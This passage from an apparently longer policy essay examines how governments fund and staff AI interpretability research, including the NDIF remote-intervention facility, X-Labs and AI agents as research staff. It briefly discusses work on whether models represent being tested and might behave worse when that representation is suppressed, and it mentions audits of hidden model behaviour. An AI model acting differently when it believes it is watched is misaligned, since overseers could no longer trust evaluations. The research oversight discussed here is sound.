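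Governments have recruited from the leading laboratories too. In 2024 Geoffrey Irving, who coauthored the British lie detection study, left Google DeepMind for what is now the AI Security Institute. The same year Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit, became head of AI safety at the American institute that preceded NIST's AI center. These moves show that a government can hire a few leading researchers for less than a company would pay, but not that it can hire dozens or keep them.

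### Recent experience and conflicts of interest

Recent experience is especially valuable in interpretability. Sparse autoencoders went from a promising result to a lower priority at DeepMind in about a year and a half. A manager who had left research five years earlier might not have known which baselines to ask for, while someone who had just left a company laboratory would probably have heard about unpublished failures.

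The same person may own shares in a company whose methods the program tests, or hope to work there afterward. US officials generally may not decide matters that affect their own finances or those of an employer with whom they are negotiating a job. This rule doesn't cover a company they only hope will hire them in three years. DARPA's short appointments make this gap worse, because every manager will soon need another job.

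Some arrangements tie officials even more closely to outside employers. Under a federal pilot program described in a law in the government's govinfo archive, outside organizations could assign their employees to a government agency and continue to pay them. The organizations could not pass the cost on to the government through their contracts, which protected taxpayers, but the employees still depended on those organizations for their pay. The authority for the program expired in September 2025.

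Universities also lend people. Russell is on temporary assignment to NSF from the University of Southern California, according to *Adam Russell*, a page from the university's Information Sciences Institute. A professor on loan has less reason to favor an AI company but may favor colleagues, and in a small field the manager will know many of the applicants.

A manager can also be biased without any money at stake, and rules on shareholdings would not prevent that. For example, someone who spent three years developing sparse autoencoders might sincerely believe that one more improvement would make them work.

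Excluding everyone with recent company experience would do a program more harm than good. It would be better to let them choose the problems and teams, and have someone else do the scoring. In TrojAI, IARPA's managers could have done little to help a favored team because NIST ran every detector on hidden models. AI Forge has no such examiner, so conflicts of interest matter more there.

### Training researchers for companies

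According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 71% of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, up from about 41% in 2011. The share who stayed in academia fell from about 42% to 20% over the same period.

Two researchers who helped build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a public facility for studying large models, later took different paths. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) lists Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller as authors at Northeastern University. Marks now works at Anthropic, while Mueller went on to lead the public Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. NSF paid for the facility, but the foundation Open Philanthropy supported Marks's work and a private fellowship supported Mueller's, so neither researcher's work can be credited entirely to public money.

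Whether a grant enlarges the field depends on what its students would have done otherwise. Suppose a program trains 20 doctoral students in interpretability, 10 of whom would have studied it anyway. The program has added 10 researchers to the field, even if 14 of the 20 later join companies. It would have added none if all 20 would have studied interpretability anyway, even if they all stayed at universities.

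Students who join companies may still make AI safer, perhaps sooner than they could at a university, because they can study the most capable models. But the public loses some of the independence it paid for. An Anthropic employee can't publish a critical test of Claude without the company's consent, and a researcher at OpenAI has no access to Claude's internal activity. A program meant to produce independent examiners therefore has to create jobs for them after they graduate, which one-year awards don't do.

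Cuts to ordinary grants make the problem harder. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* reports that NSF has canceled or suspended about 1,400 grants since early 2025. The agency made about 8,800 new research grants in fiscal year 2025, down from 11,000 the year before. A new interpretability program may therefore mostly support researchers who have lost other funding. That could be worth doing, but it would keep the field from shrinking rather than make it grow.

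### Who may lead a project

Citizenship rules, which vary by program, narrow the pool further. AI Forge requires its lead investigators to be US citizens or permanent residents. X-Labs, the new NSF program that Russell runs, bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from senior posts, even if they are also citizens of another country, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. They may hold junior posts.

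A Chinese citizen with permanent residence could therefore lead an AI Forge project, with government approval, but not hold a senior post in an X-Lab. An Indian citizen on a work visa could hold the senior post but not lead the AI Forge project. Both restrictions matter because many computer science doctoral students and young professors in the United States come from abroad.

The government has reason to be cautious if a project handles military data or unpublished weaknesses in AI systems. It has less reason to be cautious about AI Forge's interpretability work, which teams are supposed to release under open licenses. The National Deep Inference Fabric is less restrictive, and its publicly funded computers are open to researchers of any citizenship who have a US affiliation or collaborator.

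### Experiments on a model hosted elsewhere

Many researchers can't run a large model. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. The laboratory would also have to split the model among the processors and adapt its experiment to the split.

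Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Better open models were available by then, which suggests that cost and engineering were part of what kept researchers from using them.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models running on shared computers. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. A company's ordinary online service takes a prompt and returns an answer, while NDIF also lets researchers read and change what happens in between. The paper gives an example in which a researcher gives a small Llama model the words "The truth is the" and strongly activates three neurons in one layer. The change makes the model reverse its meaning and continue with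 a word such as "lie". To run such an experiment through NDIF:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of code on an ordinary computer, using a free tool called NNsight. The code names the model, the prompt, the neurons to change and the results to keep.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code immediately. It converts the code into an intervention graph, a description of every operation and the point in the model where it belongs.
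3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, which forwards it to the machines that hold the model.
4. The model processes the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, the machines replace the three neurons' values and then let the model finish.
5. NDIF sends back only the results the researcher asked to keep.

A researcher's change affects only their own run, so many people can share one copy of the model. They can also test the code on a small model at home and then switch to the large one by changing a few words.

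In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster than a dedicated machine for those with 3 billion or more, because sending a request takes less time than loading a large model. Petals, an older shared system, was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary use but much slower for interventions, because it sends the model's internal activity to the researcher's computer to be changed and then back again.

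NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build NDIF, six times the size of the largest awards in AI Forge's first round. NDIF's full cost is higher because it runs on DeltaAI, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that NSF funds separately. When NSF increased its funding for the supercomputer in 2024, one of DeltaAI's leaders said that most academic AI researchers could not work with models of hundreds of billions of parameters, according to insideHPC's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8M to NCSA for Delta, DeltaAI HPC* (2024).

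It is harder to say how much research NDIF has made possible. One of its web pages lists 32 papers, and another gives a total of more than 110. The larger figure includes work done with NNsight, which anyone can run on their own hardware, so some of those studies may not have needed NDIF's shared computers. NDIF (2025) has also published tutorials that reproduce the main figures of recent papers, including one on whether language models make good use of all their layers. Few researchers are paid to repeat other people's experiments, but a shared facility makes it cheap to do so.

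NDIF is a good example of public money supporting work that would not otherwise happen. Companies have built similar tools for their own staff, but they have little reason to host other companies' models for free and let outsiders examine the models' internals. NSF funded NDIF with an ordinary grant, which suggests that a government can support some of the most useful work in this field without a DARPA-style program.

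### What open models leave out

NDIF's largest models are Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer open models still trail the best closed ones. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a May 2026 evaluation in which NIST's AI center found that open models were behind the American frontier and that the gap was growing.

Researchers can learn a lot from open models. If a method can't beat a simple probe on Llama, its developers should have to show why it can be trusted on Claude. Basic mechanisms, such as how a model copies a word from earlier in a text, may also be similar in many models.

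A model's behavior depends partly on its training, and companies keep much of that secret. A study of Llama might show how that model represents the idea that it is being tested. Nobody could infer from this whether the newest Claude has a similar representation, or whether Claude would behave worse if researchers suppressed that representation. Anthropic tested the effect of suppressing such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

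Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF provides no access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude, but they argue that companies could offer a similar service without giving away their parameters. A company would run a researcher's intervention graph on its own machines and return only the results. Anthropic already had an internal system, Garçon, that let its researchers inspect models remotely. Garçon ran any code the researchers wrote, which would be unsafe with outsiders, but a company can check an intervention graph before running it.

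A company would still have reasons to refuse access. An outsider who could read enough of a model's internal activity might learn trade secrets, and the paper warns that the same access could help people exploit the model's weaknesses. A company could reduce both risks by approving each researcher and limiting how much data leaves its machines. But it would then control who could criticize its model, unless a government body approved the researchers instead.

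So far companies have mostly offered outsiders more access to models' outputs. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models through ChatGPT. Like AI Forge's cloud credits, this helps researchers run baselines but doesn't let them examine what happens inside a model.

### Funding teams instead of projects

NSF announced the $1.5 billion X-Labs program in May 2026 to support independent research organizations. Russell told Ruiz that he had long wondered whether the government could bet on teams rather than projects. The first of three phases was due to start in December and last nine months. Each team can receive up to $1.5 million in that phase to organize itself and plan. Teams must also make enough technical progress to move skeptics "from disbelief to doubt", a phrase Russell brought from DARPA.

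The Institute for Progress argues in *How X-Labs can unleash AI-driven scientific breakthroughs* that ambitious work with AI needs full-time engineers and scientists who share tools and can change direction as experiments unfold, and that federal research funding is poorly suited to such teams. A professor with two doctoral students can invent a way to trace a model's computations, but it takes permanent staff to make the method work on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and to keep it working as models change.

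An interpretability X-Lab could offer those jobs, and its researchers could spend several years testing companies' methods without working for one. But the first round covers only quantum systems and instruments for sensing and imaging, so an interpretability team would have to wait for a later round with a suitable topic.

The $1.5 billion would not support many laboratories for long. *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, an early proposal from rebuilding.tech, called for 20 laboratories with $10 million to $50 million a year each. At those rates, the money would last between 18 months and seven and a half years.

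Critics can also object to starting new institutions while NSF is making fewer ordinary grants. Correa (2026) replies in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* that X-Labs accounts for only about 2% of NSF's research budget and that uncertain times call for experiments with funding. This is reasonable for science in general, but a new interpretability laboratory would at first recruit from the same small group of experts as universities and companies, and it would have no more access to closed models than they have.

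### AI agents as research staff

AI agents could relieve the shortage of people. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

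Agents could do much of the work in interpretability research, such as training the same probe on a hundred datasets, repeating an analysis on a randomized network, or trying several prompts as a baseline. They already carry out the audits in AuditBench and the inexpensive investigations by Karvonen and colleagues. A program manager could therefore reasonably require far more comparisons from each team in 2027 than DARPA could have asked of its Explainable AI teams in 2017.

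Agents' weakness at inference code matters more here than it might elsewhere, because a facility like NDIF consists largely of such code. The code has to let outside users interrupt a model's computations without disturbing other users' work. Experienced engineers will probably remain hard to replace in this role for a while, although agents seem to be improving quickly, judging by the March and October figures.

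How much time agents save depends on how long it takes to check their work. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours altogether. Agents complete 46 correctly, and people have to do the other 54, which takes 162 hours. Someone also has to check all 100 results to find out which are right. If each check takes half an hour, the total is 212 hours, and the team saves 88. If each check takes an hour and a half, the total is 312 hours, 12 more than without agents.

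Checking a probe's accuracy on new data takes minutes, but checking an agent's explanation of why a model refused a request could take longer than the agent took to write it. Agents can also produce convincing but wrong explanations much faster than people can. Tests with known answers become more valuable as agents improve because they keep checking quick.

### Is compute replacing people?

Using agents to make up for a shortage of staff also raises computing costs. If five academic researchers used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher, they would need $3 million of it a year, twice the limit for an entire project in AI Forge's first round. One person who matched OpenAI's heaviest users, who reach $23,000 a day, would spend that $1.5 million limit in about 65 working days. A university team might need far less, and AI Forge budgets for computing separately. But a program that plans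 its budget around salaries, as DARPA's earlier ones could, may leave its teams short of computing.

For routine experiments, the scarce resource is probably shifting from people to compute. This favors companies, which own or rent most of the computing power. But it also makes a government's task simpler, because a government can buy computing in bulk and share it among many teams, as NSF does with NDIF, more easily than it can outbid a company for a researcher.

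A government program would need skilled researchers and access to companies' models, as well as money for computing. Someone still has to notice that a baseline is too weak or that a test model's secret is too easy to find, and a few such people could now direct much more work than before. They would be most useful if they could experiment on the models companies sell. A government may have to negotiate that access with the companies or require it by law.
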